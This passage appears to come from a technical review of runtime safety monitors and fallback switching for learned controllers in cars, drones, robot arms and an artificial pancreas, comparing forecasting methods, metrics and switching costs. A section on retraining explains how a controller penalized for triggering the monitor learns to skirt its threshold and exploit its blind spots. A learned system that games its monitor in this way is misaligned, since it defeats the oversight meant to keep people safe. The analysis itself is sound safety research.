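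Their monitor predicts the violation itself. It first feeds the vehicle's last five states (position, speed and heading) into a neural network, which forecasts the next five. It then calculates a predicted robustness, ρ̂, from this forecast.

The forecast may be wrong, especially in unfamiliar conditions, so the monitor needs an error margin. Conformal prediction sets one from past errors. If 90% of earlier forecasts overestimated the robustness by no more than 0.8 m, the monitor uses a margin of 0.8 m. Standard conformal prediction fixes this margin in advance and assumes that new data resemble the data used to set it. Adaptive conformal prediction does not make this assumption and keeps adjusting the margin during operation.

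The monitor can check each forecast five steps later, when the true robustness is known. Let δ be the target share of misses, meaning forecasts whose error exceeds the margin. Let δₜ be the monitor's current setting, and let eₜ be 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. The update is

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

where γ sets the speed of adjustment. The new margin C is the value that a share 1 − δₜ of recorded errors do not exceed. Lin and colleagues use δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. Starting from 0.1, a miss lowers the setting to 0.0955, which widens the margin, and a success raises it to 0.1005, which narrows it. A miss moves the setting nine times as far as a success, so the adjustments balance when one forecast in ten misses.

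The monitor raises an alarm if the predicted robustness ρ̂ is less than the margin C. In the earlier example, ρ̂ is 0.6 m, so the monitor raises an alarm with a margin of 0.8 m but not with a margin of 0.4 m.

Poor forecasts widen the margin, which leads to false alarms. To counter this, the monitor saves stretches of driving with large forecast errors. The software sorts these into groups of similar movements and trains an additional forecaster for each group, a method known as incremental learning. In operation, the monitor selects the forecaster whose group best matches the latest states. It keeps the original forecaster because retraining can reduce accuracy on movements it previously predicted well. In one test, the retrained version predicted corners better but straight sections worse.

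Lin and colleagues tested the monitor on two simulated vehicles, each controlled by a neural network. The first was an F1Tenth car, a small model racing car, in a corridor 1.5 m wide. It steered using 21 laser distance measurements and had to stay more than 0.3 m from the walls. To create unfamiliar conditions, the researchers removed some measurements or added noise. The second was a racing car that had to stay more than 5.4 m from other vehicles. Its controller had trained with one other vehicle on the track and faced up to five in the tests.

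The table shows average results over ten trials in the most severe conditions. The longest possible lead time is five steps.

| Condition | Method | Recall | Precision | Lead time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five measurements missing | Forecast alone | 0.48 | 1.00 | 2.91 |
| | With adaptive margin | 0.56 | 0.92 | 3.11 |
| | With margin and incremental learning | 0.94 | 0.76 | 4.75 |
| Strongest noise | Forecast alone | 0.79 | 0.97 | 4.02 |
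| | With adaptive margin | 0.96 | 0.61 | 4.80 |
| | With margin and incremental learning | 0.98 | 0.79 | 4.89 |
| Up to five other vehicles | Forecast alone | 0.82 | 0.71 | 4.16 |
| | With adaptive margin | 0.97 | 0.54 | 4.88 |
| | With margin and incremental learning | 0.98 | 0.59 | 4.93 |

The adaptive margin raised recall and lowered precision in every condition. Incremental learning then recovered some of the lost precision, except when measurements were missing, where it greatly raised recall instead. Even with the full method, about four in ten alarms in traffic were false.

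Lin and colleagues retrained the forecaster separately for each changed condition, so the results with incremental learning apply to a monitor that has already gathered data in that condition. The results with only the adaptive margin better indicate how a monitor would perform when it first encounters a condition. With five measurements missing, that monitor caught little more than half of the dangers.

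### What the guarantee covers

The adaptive method has a mathematical guarantee about its error margin. Over T steps, the average probability that a forecast's error stays within the margin is at least

1 − δ − (δ + γ)/(Tγ)

With the settings above, the lower limit is 0.9 − 21/T. It is about 80% over 200 steps, the longest run of the F1Tenth car, and approaches 90% only over long periods. Over fewer than 24 steps, it is below zero and so guarantees nothing.

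The adaptive method's guarantee holds however much conditions change, which is an advantage over a fixed margin. With up to five other vehicles on the track, ordinary conformal prediction covered only 64% of the errors, against a target of 90%. In Lin and colleagues' tests without incremental learning, the adaptive method stayed within its theoretical limits.

A monitor can average 90% over time and still fail at the worst moments. If 5% of a drive is dangerous, the monitor could misjudge every dangerous step and still reach 90% overall. This matters in practice because forecasting tends to be hardest on the most difficult parts of a drive. Lin and colleagues' plots show the share of safe steps dropping suddenly at places such as sharp corners.

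A second result puts an upper bound on the average risk of a violation when the monitor never raises an alarm. Neither result guarantees a particular recall, precision or lead time. Both assume that the monitor has error-free data on the map, the vehicle's state and the position of every obstacle.

### Earlier tests on an artificial pancreas and a driving assistant

Older work had already compared the lead time with the time a rescue would need. In *Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues studied OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program, and an artificial pancreas, which measures a diabetic patient's blood glucose and controls an insulin pump.

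The monitor checks whether a command is dangerous in the current context. For example, continuing the same insulin dose is normally harmless, but it becomes dangerous when glucose is below target and falling while active insulin is high and not decreasing. Experts write such rules in signal temporal logic, and software learns the exact thresholds from recorded runs.

Zhou and colleagues injected faults into the controller's variables to produce hazards. Each fault set a variable to zero, froze it, pushed it to its maximum or minimum, or shifted its value. They ran 8,820 simulations on each of two patient simulators and 4,800 on OpenPilot. Between 34% and 40% of the runs led to a hazard. On average, the hazard came 6.4 s after the fault in driving and about three hours after it in one of the artificial pancreas systems. In 7% of that system's hazardous runs, the hazard began before the fault,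 so the fault could not have caused it.

The faulty runs were also useful for training. Thresholds learned from fault-free data missed 27% of hazards in the artificial pancreas, compared with 2% for thresholds learned from faulty data. However, the test faults were of the same kinds as the training faults, so the monitor may do worse on unanticipated kinds of faults.

Zhou and colleagues scored the monitors in two ways. The first counts each sample and accepts any alarm within a tolerance window before the hazard. The second splits each run at the start of the fault and counts each part once. The table compares two of their monitors on the first patient simulator.

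| Monitor | False-alarm rate per sample | F1 per sample | False-alarm rate per part of a run | F1 per part of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with learned thresholds | 1% | 0.96 | 10% | 0.86 |
| Neural network trained with the rules | 0% | 0.86 | 3% | 0.87 |

The first monitor is clearly better by one way of counting and slightly worse by the other. Its false-alarm rate is ten times as high per part of a run as per sample, because a single false alarm makes the whole part count as a false alarm. Even 1% per sample can be a lot. The driving simulation had five steps per second, so that rate would mean 180 false-alarm steps per hour.

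Accuracy can be misleading. A conventional monitor based on a model of the car was right in 79% of samples but missed 90% of the hazards. Zhou and colleagues measure reaction time from detection to hazard, and this monitor's average was negative, meaning that on average it raised the alarm after the hazard had begun.

The paper's own rule-based monitor gave an average warning of 2 to 3 s in driving, which the paper compares with a safe following time of 2 to 3 s. In the artificial pancreas, the average warning was about 100 minutes, longer than the 60 to 90 minutes insulin takes to reach its peak effect. These comparisons are more informative than lead time alone, but an average hides the shortest warnings, as with the humanoid robot.

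They also trained a network to estimate the time left before a hazard. Dismissing alarms for hazards that the network estimated were far off reduced the false-alarm rate by 44% to 62%. For the artificial pancreas, though, the estimate was wrong by 45 minutes on average, so this method could also dismiss an urgent alarm.

### Forecasting an aircraft's distance from the centre line

The monitors described so far use the machine's state or commands. In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) also used the learned component's outputs, the recent history of a safety metric, and operating conditions such as cloud cover. Their method doesn't need access to the neural network's internals, which is useful when a supplier keeps them secret.

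One test system was a simulated taxiing aircraft that followed the centre line by camera, much like Cofer's. The safety metric was the aircraft's actual distance from the line minus 5 m. Its sign is the reverse of robustness, so zero or more is a violation. An aircraft 3 m from the line, for example, has a metric of −2 m. The other system was a car that had to stay in its lane. The prediction horizon for both was 3 s, based on the minimum time a person needs to take over. An automatic fallback may need more or less time.

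Sharifi and colleagues forecast a range of possible values, so that the monitor can act on a pessimistic one. They scored each forecast with a quantile loss, which penalises errors in one direction more than the other. At the 95% level, the loss penalises a prediction that is too low, and therefore too optimistic about safety, 19 times as much as one that is too high by the same amount.

Sharifi and colleagues compared four forecasting networks. The Temporal Fusion Transformer had the lowest error for the aircraft's distance at every quantile level tested. At the median, its normalised loss was 0.012, compared with 0.030 to 0.062 for the others. For the car, which had far less data, it was the worst of the four at the median but the best at levels from 95% upwards, which matter most for a cautious monitor. They also found it the most accurate at predicting imminent violations.

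An accurate forecast of the metric doesn't guarantee good warnings, because most errors don't affect the alarm. Predicting −4 m when the true value is −2 m is a large error that leaves the alarm unchanged, but predicting −0.1 m when it is 0.1 m misses a violation.

The start of a violation is also harder to predict than its continuation. In many of the simulations, the aircraft followed an imaginary line more than 5 m from the real one. If a test includes steps where the aircraft is already too far away, a forecaster can score well by predicting that nothing will change. Evaluators should therefore score new violations separately.

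### Setting the alarm threshold for a robot arm

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of alarm thresholds on robot arms controlled by vision-language-action policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. At each step, a small additional network uses the policy's internal values to estimate the risk that the task will fail. Failure means not finishing the task, which may or may not be dangerous.

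Conformal prediction uses the scores of successful runs to set an alarm threshold for each moment of the task. Lowering the setting α raises these thresholds, which leads to fewer false alarms but more missed failures.

SAFECAST's training and calibration data also include runs with altered conditions, such as extra objects on the table or reworded instructions. The table shows SAFECAST's F1 scores for the policies π0 and π0-FAST.

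| α | π0 in simulation | π0 on a real robot | π0-FAST on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.944 | 0.203 | 0.615 |
| 0.10 | 0.895 | 0.303 | 0.686 |
| 0.50 | 0.733 | 0.581 | 0.841 |
| 0.90 | 0.658 | 0.665 | 0.796 |
| Always predict failure | 0.527 | 0.732 | 0.765 |

The best threshold depends on the system. For π0, the lowest α was best in simulation and the highest was best on the real robot. Copying π0's alarm setting from simulation to the real robot would have meant using the worst value in the table for that robot. For π0-FAST, a middle value was best.

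The real-robot calibration sets were also small, with at most 23 successful runs for π0 and 31 for π0-FAST. Conformal prediction normally needs at least 49 to calibrate an α of 0.02.

On the real robot with π0, predicting failure for every run had a higher F1 score than any detector at any setting. This strategy catches every failure, and its precision equals the share of runs that fail, so its F1 of 0.732 means that about 58% of runs failed. When failures are that common, constant alarms score well on F1. F1 also doesn't show whether a low score comes from missed failures or false alarms, so evaluators should report the two separately.

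Rajaprakash and colleagues also compared detectors across thresholds by plotting recall against the false-alarm rate and measuring the area under the curve. A larger area means the score separates failures from successes better. Averaged over the settings, the area for π0 on the real robot was 0.381 with SAFECAST and 0.263 with an earlier detector trained without the altered runs. For π0-FAST, the areas were 0.666 and 0.550. These gains are better evidence of improved prediction than F1 at one threshold, but they don't show which threshold to use.

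### Does better prediction mean better switching?

In a hypothetical example, two monitors run on 1,000 scenarios, 80 of which would end in a crash. The fallback prevents a crash if and only if it gets at least 2 s of warning.

| | Dangers with an alarm | Alarms at least 2 s early | False alarms | F1 | Crashes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning monitor | 64 | 64 | 40 | 0.70 | 64 |
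| Late-warning monitor | 76 | 40 | 40 | 0.78 | 40 |

The late-warning monitor has the better F1 score but prevents fewer crashes. With a fallback that needed only half a second, it might prevent more. Which monitor prevents more crashes therefore depends on the fallback as well as the predictions.

The right threshold depends on the fallback too. Let p be the probability of a violation, L the harm it would cause, N the harm of a needless intervention, and q the share of violations that the fallback prevents. If the monitor must decide now, switching is worthwhile when

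p × q × L > (1 − p) × N, or equivalently p > N / (N + qL)

If a crash is 100 times as bad as a needless intervention and the fallback prevents 90% of crashes, the monitor should switch whenever the probability of a crash is above 1.1%. If the fallback prevents only 10%, the threshold rises to 9.1%. If a needless intervention is half as bad as a crash, as it might be for a drone that has to land by parachute, the threshold is 36% with the fallback that prevents 90% of crashes. If there is time, the monitor can also wait for a more certain forecast, as the F-16's system does.

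None of the four studies in this section tested its predictions with an automatic fallback. Zhou and colleagues assume that a patient or driver responds to the alarm, so they treat false alarms as a nuisance rather than a danger. But a false alarm can be dangerous if it automatically makes a car brake in traffic. Tests with a fallback suggest that there can be a large gap between how well a monitor detects problems and how well it prevents accidents. The humanoid robot's monitor raised alarms far more reliably than it prevented falls, and Safety Gain fell sharply when Guerin and colleagues counted accidents instead of perception errors.

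Connecting a fallback can also change the predictions. Suppose Lin and colleagues' monitor predicts a robustness of −0.3 m, the fallback takes over, and the true value turns out to be 1.0 m. The monitor would record the forecast as 1.3 m too low, although it may have been right about the learned controller. Repeated successful takeovers would narrow the error margin and make later alarms less likely. Incremental learning could worsen this by training new forecasters on data from the takeovers. The designers would have to exclude forecasts whose outcome the fallback had changed, which would leave the monitor with the least feedback about the most dangerous situations.

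## What does switching for safety cost in control performance?

Switching usually reduces performance even when the warning is correct and early, because the fallback does the machine's job less well than the learned controller. The share of time under the fallback is a poor measure of the harm from switching, because some of the performance loss builds up after the learned controller resumes control, and some of the harm is a new danger that the fallback creates.

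### The price of one intervention

Slower operation is the easiest performance loss to see. Desai and colleagues' drone took more than twice as long to fly its route under the fallback as under the unverified controller. A fallback can also be less accurate or fail to finish the task.

Switching to the fallback can also reduce performance after the learned controller resumes control. Suppose the example car is driving at 10 m/s when its monitor needlessly brakes at 5 m/s² for one second. The car loses 0.25 s while braking, then another 0.63 s during the 2.5 s it takes to accelerate from 5 m/s back to 10 m/s at 2 m/s². More than two thirds of the delay therefore occurs under the learned controller. If the fallback brakes for two seconds instead, the car stops and loses 3.5 s in total, twice as much as it would lose in two separate one-second interventions. The fallback is active for two seconds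 in both cases, so the mode time ratio is the same, and evaluators have to measure the delay itself.

Switching controllers can also disturb the system being controlled. *Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) used a simulated car whose fallback controller couldn't handle the learned controller's top speed, so the software had to slow the car as part of the switch to the fallback. To save computing power, the software ran only one controller at a time. The idle controller therefore had no information about the car's current state and had to run in the background for a while before it could take over.

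The fallback also brings its own dangers, such as a rear-end collision after hard braking. When Luo and colleagues tested their fallback on its own, it finished none of its 30 runs on one of the four tracks. A measure such as Availability Cost records lost progress but not jolts or near misses, so it can't capture all of these drawbacks.

### Plotting violations against performance

A monitor's threshold determines how much performance is lost for safety. Comparing two monitors at one threshold each can therefore mislead, because one may be set more cautiously. It is fairer to run each monitor at many thresholds on the same scenarios and plot the violation rate against the loss of performance. Each monitor's curve then runs from using the learned controller all the time to using the fallback all the time.

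In the following invented test, a car makes 1,000 trips at each setting. Without a monitor, an average trip takes 100 s and 80 trips end in a crash. Under the fallback alone, a trip takes 200 s and five end in a crash. (The times cover only trips that finished at every setting.)

| Setting | Fixed distance threshold | Threshold adjusted to speed | Learned risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late switch | 101 s, 40 crashes | 101 s, 24 crashes | 102 s, 30 crashes |
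| Middle | 106 s, 18 crashes | 103 s, 12 crashes | 104 s, 9 crashes |
| Early switch | 118 s, 8 crashes | 108 s, 6 crashes | 115 s, 7 crashes |

Monitor A dominates monitor B if, for every setting of B, A has a setting that is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The speed-adjusted monitor dominates the fixed one, so it is the better choice however someone weighs time against safety. At 101 s it has fewer crashes, and its middle and early settings are faster and safer than the fixed monitor's.

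The operator has to set a crash limit before choosing between the speed-adjusted monitor and the risk score, because neither is better at every limit. If the operator accepts at most ten crashes per 1,000 trips, the risk score is better, because it meets that limit at 104 s, compared with 108 s for the speed-adjusted monitor. If the operator accepts at most six, only the speed-adjusted monitor meets the limit. An average over the whole curve would hide this difference because it includes settings that nobody would use.

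A designer can also choose between settings at random. If the speed-adjusted monitor uses its middle setting on half the trips and its early setting on the other half, it averages 105.5 s and nine crashes. The risk score at 104 s still does better, so its advantage is not an artifact of which settings were tested. The safe end of the curve is the hardest part to measure, because a difference between six and seven crashes in 1,000 trips is almost no evidence that one monitor is safer.

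### Late commands on a simulated highway

A monitor can reduce one kind of violation while increasing another. Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, found such a case when they studied delay. They trained a highway-driving controller with reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards. During training, the simulator paused until the network issued each command. They then changed the simulator so that traffic kept moving between the network's observation and its command.

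The network performed badly at longer delays. The probability of leaving the lane was 0.01% with a fixed delay of 0.1 s, 23% at 0.2 s and 54% at 0.3 s. The 10th percentile of time to collision (the value that only the most dangerous tenth of cases fall below) dropped from 28 s without delay to under 12 s with a delay of 0.3 s.

Su and colleagues' monitor switches controllers based on how late an observation is, not on how dangerous the situation is. When the delay exceeds a limit of either 0.1 s or 0.2 s, the monitor switches to one of two simple rule-based fallback controllers. The two limits and two fallbacks give four configurations. In the main test, the delays were random and the monitor drew its configuration from a weighted mix of the four.

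They chose the weights by modeling the switch as a Markov decision process, which describes choices whose results are partly random. The designer sets hard limits on some quantities and a formula for the overall penalty on the rest, and the software finds the mix with the lowest penalty that respects the limits. Here the quantities were time to collision, headway (the time gap to the vehicle ahead), lane departures and use of the fallback. The penalty was the mean squared distance from a set of targets that no mix could meet in full.

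The table shows simulation results with this mix. For each delay, a "short" time to collision is one below the unswitched car's 10th percentile, and a "short" headway is one below its median. The unswitched car therefore always scores 10% and 50% on these measures.

| Average delay | Short time to collision, with switching | Short headway, with switching | Lane departure, no switching | Lane departure, with switching |
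|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 s | 10.4% | 41.3% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| 0.15 s | 6.5% | 28.2% | 3.5% | 10.0% |
| 0.20 s | 4.0% | 22.0% | 11.5% | 17.2% |
| 0.25 s | 2.1% | 17.8% | 19.2% | 26.8% |
| 0.30 s | 1.3% | 14.3% | 28.5% | 35.7% |

The longer the delay, the more switching helped keep the car away from the vehicle ahead. At a delay of 0.30 s, it raised the 10th percentile of time to collision from 12.7 to 37.7 s. But switching made lane departures more likely at every delay. At 0.10 s, it improved only headway, while lane departures became more than six times as likely and time to collision got slightly worse.

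Su and colleagues attribute the lane departures to the fallbacks, which make decisions using only headway and time to collision and don't take the lane into account.

A single safety score would hide the increase in lane departures. If an evaluator averages the three risks, switching lowers the score from 29.5% to 17.1% at 0.30 s, which looks like a large gain in safety, although the car leaves its lane a quarter more often. At 0.10 s, the score falls from 20.2% to 18.6%, so switching appears to help even there. The result depends on the weights, and an evaluator who reports only the score has chosen them for the reader. At 0.10 s, switching comes out worse if a percentage point of lane departures counts more than 2.4 times as much as a point of either other risk. At 0.30 s, the threshold is 6.2 times.

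The weights matter even more because the risks differ in severity. A time to collision of 12 s is not an emergency for a driver who needs a second or two to brake, but leaving the lane on a busy highway may be. The comparison doesn't report collisions, so we can't tell from it which effect matters more.

Hard limits work better than weights here because they can show that a goal cannot be met. In the model with an average delay of 0.2 s, no mix of the four configurations brought lane departures below 16.4%, while the car without switching had 11.5%. A designer who set the limit at 11.5% would have learned that these fallbacks were unsuitable under any switching rule.

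In the same model, Su and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to each use of the learned controller and 2 to each use of a fallback. The lowest expected cost of any mix was 1.85. If that figure is an average per step, a fallback was in control at least 85% of the time. In that case, the table compares the learned controller with something close to the fallbacks alone, so it provides little evidence about occasional switching.

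### A fixed charge for opening the parachute

Designers can also build the trade-off into the switching rule, so that the monitor accounts for the downside of each intervention before making it. In an early example, *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) used a flight simulator to study a six-rotor drone that had to stay inside a box of airspace around its planned route. The fallback turned off the rotors and opened a parachute. This could not be undone, so every needless intervention ended the mission.

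They trained the monitor by reinforcement learning with these rewards:

- 0 while the drone stays inside the box
- −α for opening the parachute
- −1 for leaving the box

The designer sets the trade-off by choosing α, the penalty for opening the parachute. If the parachute always keeps the drone inside the box and rewards are not discounted over time, the monitor should open it when the probability of leaving the box is greater than α. With α = 0.1, that means a probability above 10%, or above 20% if the parachute works only half the time. With α above 1, the monitor should never open it. Because the penalty applies even when the parachute is needed, the monitor opens it slightly less readily than it would if only unnecessary deployments were penalized.

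A simulated flight has more than 250 variables, but the monitor uses only nine: the distance to the edge of the box in three directions, the speed in three directions, the wind in two, and whether the parachute is open. It multiplies each by a learned weight and adds the results to score its two options, "continue" and "deploy". Lazarus and colleagues chose this simple form over a neural network because engineers can check it.

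Training went wrong at first because reinforcement learning needs random trials, and a flight has hundreds or thousands of steps. Even a small chance of trying the parachute at each step meant that it opened in every flight, so the monitor's training data included no completed missions. The solution was to train the monitor first on flights controlled by a simpler rule, which opened the parachute whenever the drone came within a distance δ of the edge.

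That simple rule was also the baseline for the comparison. Lazarus and colleagues flew a single mission many times, testing every monitor in the same random winds, which were strong enough to push an unmonitored drone out of the box in about a quarter of flights. They varied α for the learned monitor and δ for the baseline, and plotted how often the drone stayed inside the box (vertical axis) against how often the parachute opened. (The text also describes the vertical axis another way, but that description doesn't fit its statement that the top left corner is best.) The learned monitor did better than the baseline throughout, but they show only the curves and don't give the rates, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

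The baseline was also weak because it ignored speed, like the car's fixed 11 m threshold, and wind. A rule that adjusted δ to both would have been a harder test. The simulated parachute affected only vertical motion, so the results don't show how often a real drone would drift out of the box after the parachute opened.

### Charging only for the return switch

A one-way switch suits a parachute but not a car in traffic. Luo and colleagues wanted a car that could return to its learned controller without switching back and forth. For the forward switch, their Dynamic Simplex compares the two controllers by the reward

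R = α₁ × speed − α₂ × collision likelihood

where speed is the average that the controller is expected to reach, scaled to a common range. A neural network trained on earlier simulations estimates both quantities. The monitor picks the controller with the higher reward.

For the return switch, the formula has a third term:

R = α₁ × speed − α₂ × collision likelihood − α₃ × switching cost

The switching cost is zero if the car has switched at most once. After that, it is the number of switches so far divided by the largest number possible within the planning horizon. Luo and colleagues leave this term out of the forward switch because a car should not stay in danger merely to avoid another switch. They set α₁ and α₂ to 1 and α₃, which multiplies the switching cost, to 0.5, so the penalty after four of a possible six switches is 0.33. The penalty also counts justified switches, so a car that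 has met several real dangers becomes slower to switch back even if the road is now clear.

The forward rule also weighs speed against safety. Suppose the learned controller has a scaled speed of 0.9 and a collision likelihood of 30%, and the fallback has a speed of 0.5 and a likelihood of 5%. The rewards are 0.60 and 0.45, so the learned controller stays in control even though its collision likelihood is six times as high. Luo and colleagues assume that a real vehicle would also have verified safety conditions that force a switch, but they tested the method without those conditions.

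The decision to return to the learned controller can be slower, because the fallback keeps the car safe in the meantime. The software simulates 500 possible futures over the next three stretches of road, with changing weather, traffic and camera faults, and picks the option with the best expected total reward. This took 0.94 s on average. The software allows a return only on main roads, overpasses and freeways, and not at junctions, on roundabouts or during lane changes.

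Luo and colleagues compared five set-ups in the CARLA driving simulator. They ran the learned controller alone, the fallback alone, a one-way Simplex monitor, a two-way monitor that used the immediate reward to decide when to switch in either direction, and Dynamic Simplex. Each drove every track 30 times. The table shows the median travel times for the runs without camera faults.

| Track | Learned controller | Fallback | One-way switch | Two-way, immediate reward | Dynamic Simplex |
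|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | No run finished | 253 s | 251 s | 129 s | 152 s |
| Suburb | 92 s | No run finished | No run finished | 108 s | 111 s |
| Freeway | 291 s | 607 s | 565 s | 427 s | 362 s |
| Tunnel and city | 85 s | 186 s | 146 s | 117 s | 106 s |

The one-way monitor was nearly as slow as the fallback on two tracks, and on the suburban track it failed whenever the fallback did. Two-way switching avoided both problems. Dynamic Simplex made fewer return switches than the simpler two-way monitor (for example, 2.4 per run instead of 4.5 in the city centre), but it was not always faster.

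Dynamic Simplex had its clearest advantage in runs with faults. When the centre camera was permanently blocked at a random moment, the simpler two-way monitor failed to finish 33 of 120 runs, while Dynamic Simplex failed to finish six. Dynamic Simplex probably switched at better moments. Fewer switches can't fully explain the difference, because on two of the tracks it now switched back more often than the simpler monitor. All six of its failures were on the suburban track, where the fallback also failed, so planning the return carefully did not make up for a poor fallback.

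The restriction on where the car could return also slowed the car. Without it, the median time for Dynamic Simplex on the freeway fell from 362 to 337 s, but four of 30 runs failed instead of none. The difference could be chance, though a safety-performance curve would show this kind of trade-off.

Luo and colleagues summarise safety in one score, with half for the share of the route completed, a quarter for not hitting a vehicle and a quarter for not hitting anything else. A car that completes the route but hits another vehicle scores 0.75, the same as a car that stops halfway without hitting anything. Dynamic Simplex had a median of 1 on every track, but a median doesn't reflect how bad the worst runs were. With α₁ = 1 and no switching penalty, the car was fastest and the safety score dropped. The penalty therefore seems to have improved safety somewhat, as well as smoothness, although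 its stated purpose was only to prevent frequent switching.

### A limit on the loss when the dynamics are unknown

Tests show how much switching reduces control performance, but only for the tracks and winds tested. For a narrow class of systems, *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* derives a mathematical limit on the reduction. The system moves through a series of operating modes. An outside party decides which mode comes next, and an algorithm decides when to switch and how to control the system until then. In the paper's example, a doctor moves a patient from one treatment to another, and changing too early can do harm.

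Switching too fast can destabilise a system even if every controller in it is stable. Suppose two errors, x and y, change in each step as follows:

- Controller 1 makes x equal to 0.5x + 2y, and halves y.
- Controller 2 halves x, and makes y equal to 2x + 0.5y.

Either controller on its own eventually brings both errors, x and y, to zero. But if the two alternate at every step, the errors can grow, because each controller leaves an error that the other then amplifies. Starting with controller 1 from x = 0 and y = 1, y is 4.25 after two steps and 19.1 after four.

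A minimum dwell time prevents this. The paper measures the size of the error by a quantity that, apart from random noise, shrinks by at least a share η in every step. Converting between this quantity and the actual error can cost a factor ρ in the present mode and a factor χ in the next. For the squared error to fall to a share α between switches, again apart from noise, it is enough that ρχ(1 − η)^τ ≤ α. The dwell time τ must therefore be at least

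τ = ln(ρχ/α) / −ln(1 − η)

With ρ = χ = 4, α = 0.5 and η = 0.2, that comes to 16 steps.

An algorithm that doesn't know the dynamics has to estimate η, ρ and χ from data while it controls the system. Poor estimates make it stay too long in an expensive mode. The paper calls the extra cost regret, and measures it against an algorithm that knows the dynamics and otherwise follows a similar strategy. The expected regret grows no faster than

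M^(1/4) × n^(3/4) + m

apart from logarithmic factors, where M is the number of modes, n the number of switches and m the number of "malignant" switches. A switch is malignant unless the present mode is at least as costly as the next one, by a matrix measure of long-run cost. If there were no malignant switches, 16 times as many switches would mean only eight times as much regret, so the average loss per switch would halve.

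The term m weakens this result. If a system alternates between a mode with better control performance and one with worse, every second switch is malignant. The limit then grows in proportion to the number of switches, and the average loss may not shrink.

Unlike the other fallbacks in this section, the one in this algorithm takes over when there is too little data to trust the learned controller in a mode, not when the system is close to danger. The paper shows that the number of periods under the fallback grows no faster than M times a power of the logarithm of n, and that power is four at the setting that gives the best regret. This bound guarantees that fallback use eventually becomes rare, but not soon. With two modes, and with the failure probability set to 1% and the hidden constant to 1, the bound exceeds the total number of switches until about 150,000 switches have occurred.

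The assumptions are strict. The dynamics must be linear in every mode, and the algorithm must have access to the full state and the cost function. It also needs a stabilising fallback for each mode, a starting estimate close to the true dynamics, and upper limits on several unknown quantities. Safety here means only that the expected size of the state stays under control. The state could still enter a forbidden region, so a designer can't use the result to predict how much a collision monitor will reduce control performance.

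### Correcting the learned controller

If a monitor keeps intervening for good reasons, the best remedy may be to improve the learned controller and leave the monitor's threshold unchanged. The Neural Simplex Architecture by Phan and colleagues does this during operation by retraining the learned controller after a forward switch, before returning control to it. They report that retraining made their controllers safer with little loss of performance. Luo and colleagues object that both controllers have to run in parallel while the network learns, which adds considerably to the computing load.

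Runtime-safety-guided policy repair, a related method, uses data from the fallback's interventions to adjust the learned controller. It is designed to change the controller as little as possible, since retraining can damage skills unrelated to the interventions.

If the example car's learned controller drives at obstacles at full speed, the monitor always has to brake hard at 11 m. Penalizing each forward switch in training can teach the controller to brake gently from 25 m instead. The car then never reaches the threshold, which avoids the hard braking, the handover and the slow return to speed.

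But the penalty teaches the controller to avoid triggering the monitor, which is the same as avoiding danger only if the monitor is right. A controller that is also rewarded for speed may learn to hold 10 m/s until just before the threshold, then brake fully at 11.1 m from the obstacle. With sound brakes, the car stops in time and the monitor doesn't intervene. With worn brakes that manage only 4 m/s², it hits the obstacle at over 3 m/s, and the fallback can't prevent this because it uses the same brakes. The gentler controller would have stopped in time because it started braking at 25 m, which left a margin that the monitor didn't measure and that training removed.

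Blind spots cause a similar problem. Suppose 1,000 trips contain 100 dangerous situations, of which the monitor detects 90 and misses ten. After retraining, the controller causes only nine of the kind the monitor detects, but 15 of the kind it misses, because nothing in training discouraged those. Missed dangers have risen by half, even though forward switches have fallen by 90%. The monitor's detection rate has dropped from 90% to 38% (nine of 24) without any change to the monitor, because the rate depends on which dangers the controller causes.

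Evaluators can detect this by judging the retrained controller against a standard of danger that was not used in training, for example by running it without the monitor and counting violations. They also have to retest the monitor with the new controller. If the controller is retrained during operation, the version they tested may no longer be the one in use.

How serious the problem is depends on the monitor. If it uses accurate measurements to check that the machine is within a region proven to be recoverable, a retrained controller can operate along the boundary indefinitely and the fallback will still be able to recover. If it relies on a learned risk score or an approximate model, its errors matter most at the boundary, and retraining may bring the machine there more often.

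## What if the monitor's measurements, timing or fallback fail?

Most of the fault tests described so far corrupted only the learned controller. The monitor had good measurements, decided on schedule and handed control to a fallback that worked. These tests can't show what happens when any of the measurements, timing or fallback fails.

The example car's 11 m threshold depends on the measured gap being right, the monitor deciding every 0.1 s and the brakes delivering 5 m/s². If the distance sensor reads 1 m too long, the fallback may not start braking until the car is 9 m from the obstacle, and the car will hit it at about 3 m/s. The same can happen if the monitor skips one decision. If worn brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the impact speed can reach 4.5 m/s. But if a tester only makes the learned controller drive at the obstacle at full speed, without introducing any of these faults, the car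 will stop every time.

A designer can allow for all three problems with a larger threshold:

v²/(2a) + v(T + d) + e

Here v is the speed, a is the weakest braking the designer expects, T is the control period, d is the longest extra delay and e is the largest sensor error. At 10 m/s, with a = 4 m/s², T = 0.1 s, d = 0.1 s and e = 1 m, the threshold rises from 11 m to 15.5 m. Each allowance makes the monitor brake earlier even when nothing is wrong, so designers need to know how large these errors are.

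### Timing on a rotary pendulum

Switching to the fallback too late can cause a crash. Desai and colleagues' simulated drone crashed 34 times because its computer did not run the fallback in time. Neural networks add to the problem because the software that runs them is usually built to be fast on average, and its slowest responses can take far longer than the average.

In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) tested a design for this problem on two real machines. The first was a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a pole swings freely at the arm's end. The controller keeps the pole upright by moving the arm, and must send a new command every 4 ms. The learned controller was a small neural network trained in simulation, and the fallback was a conventional linear controller.

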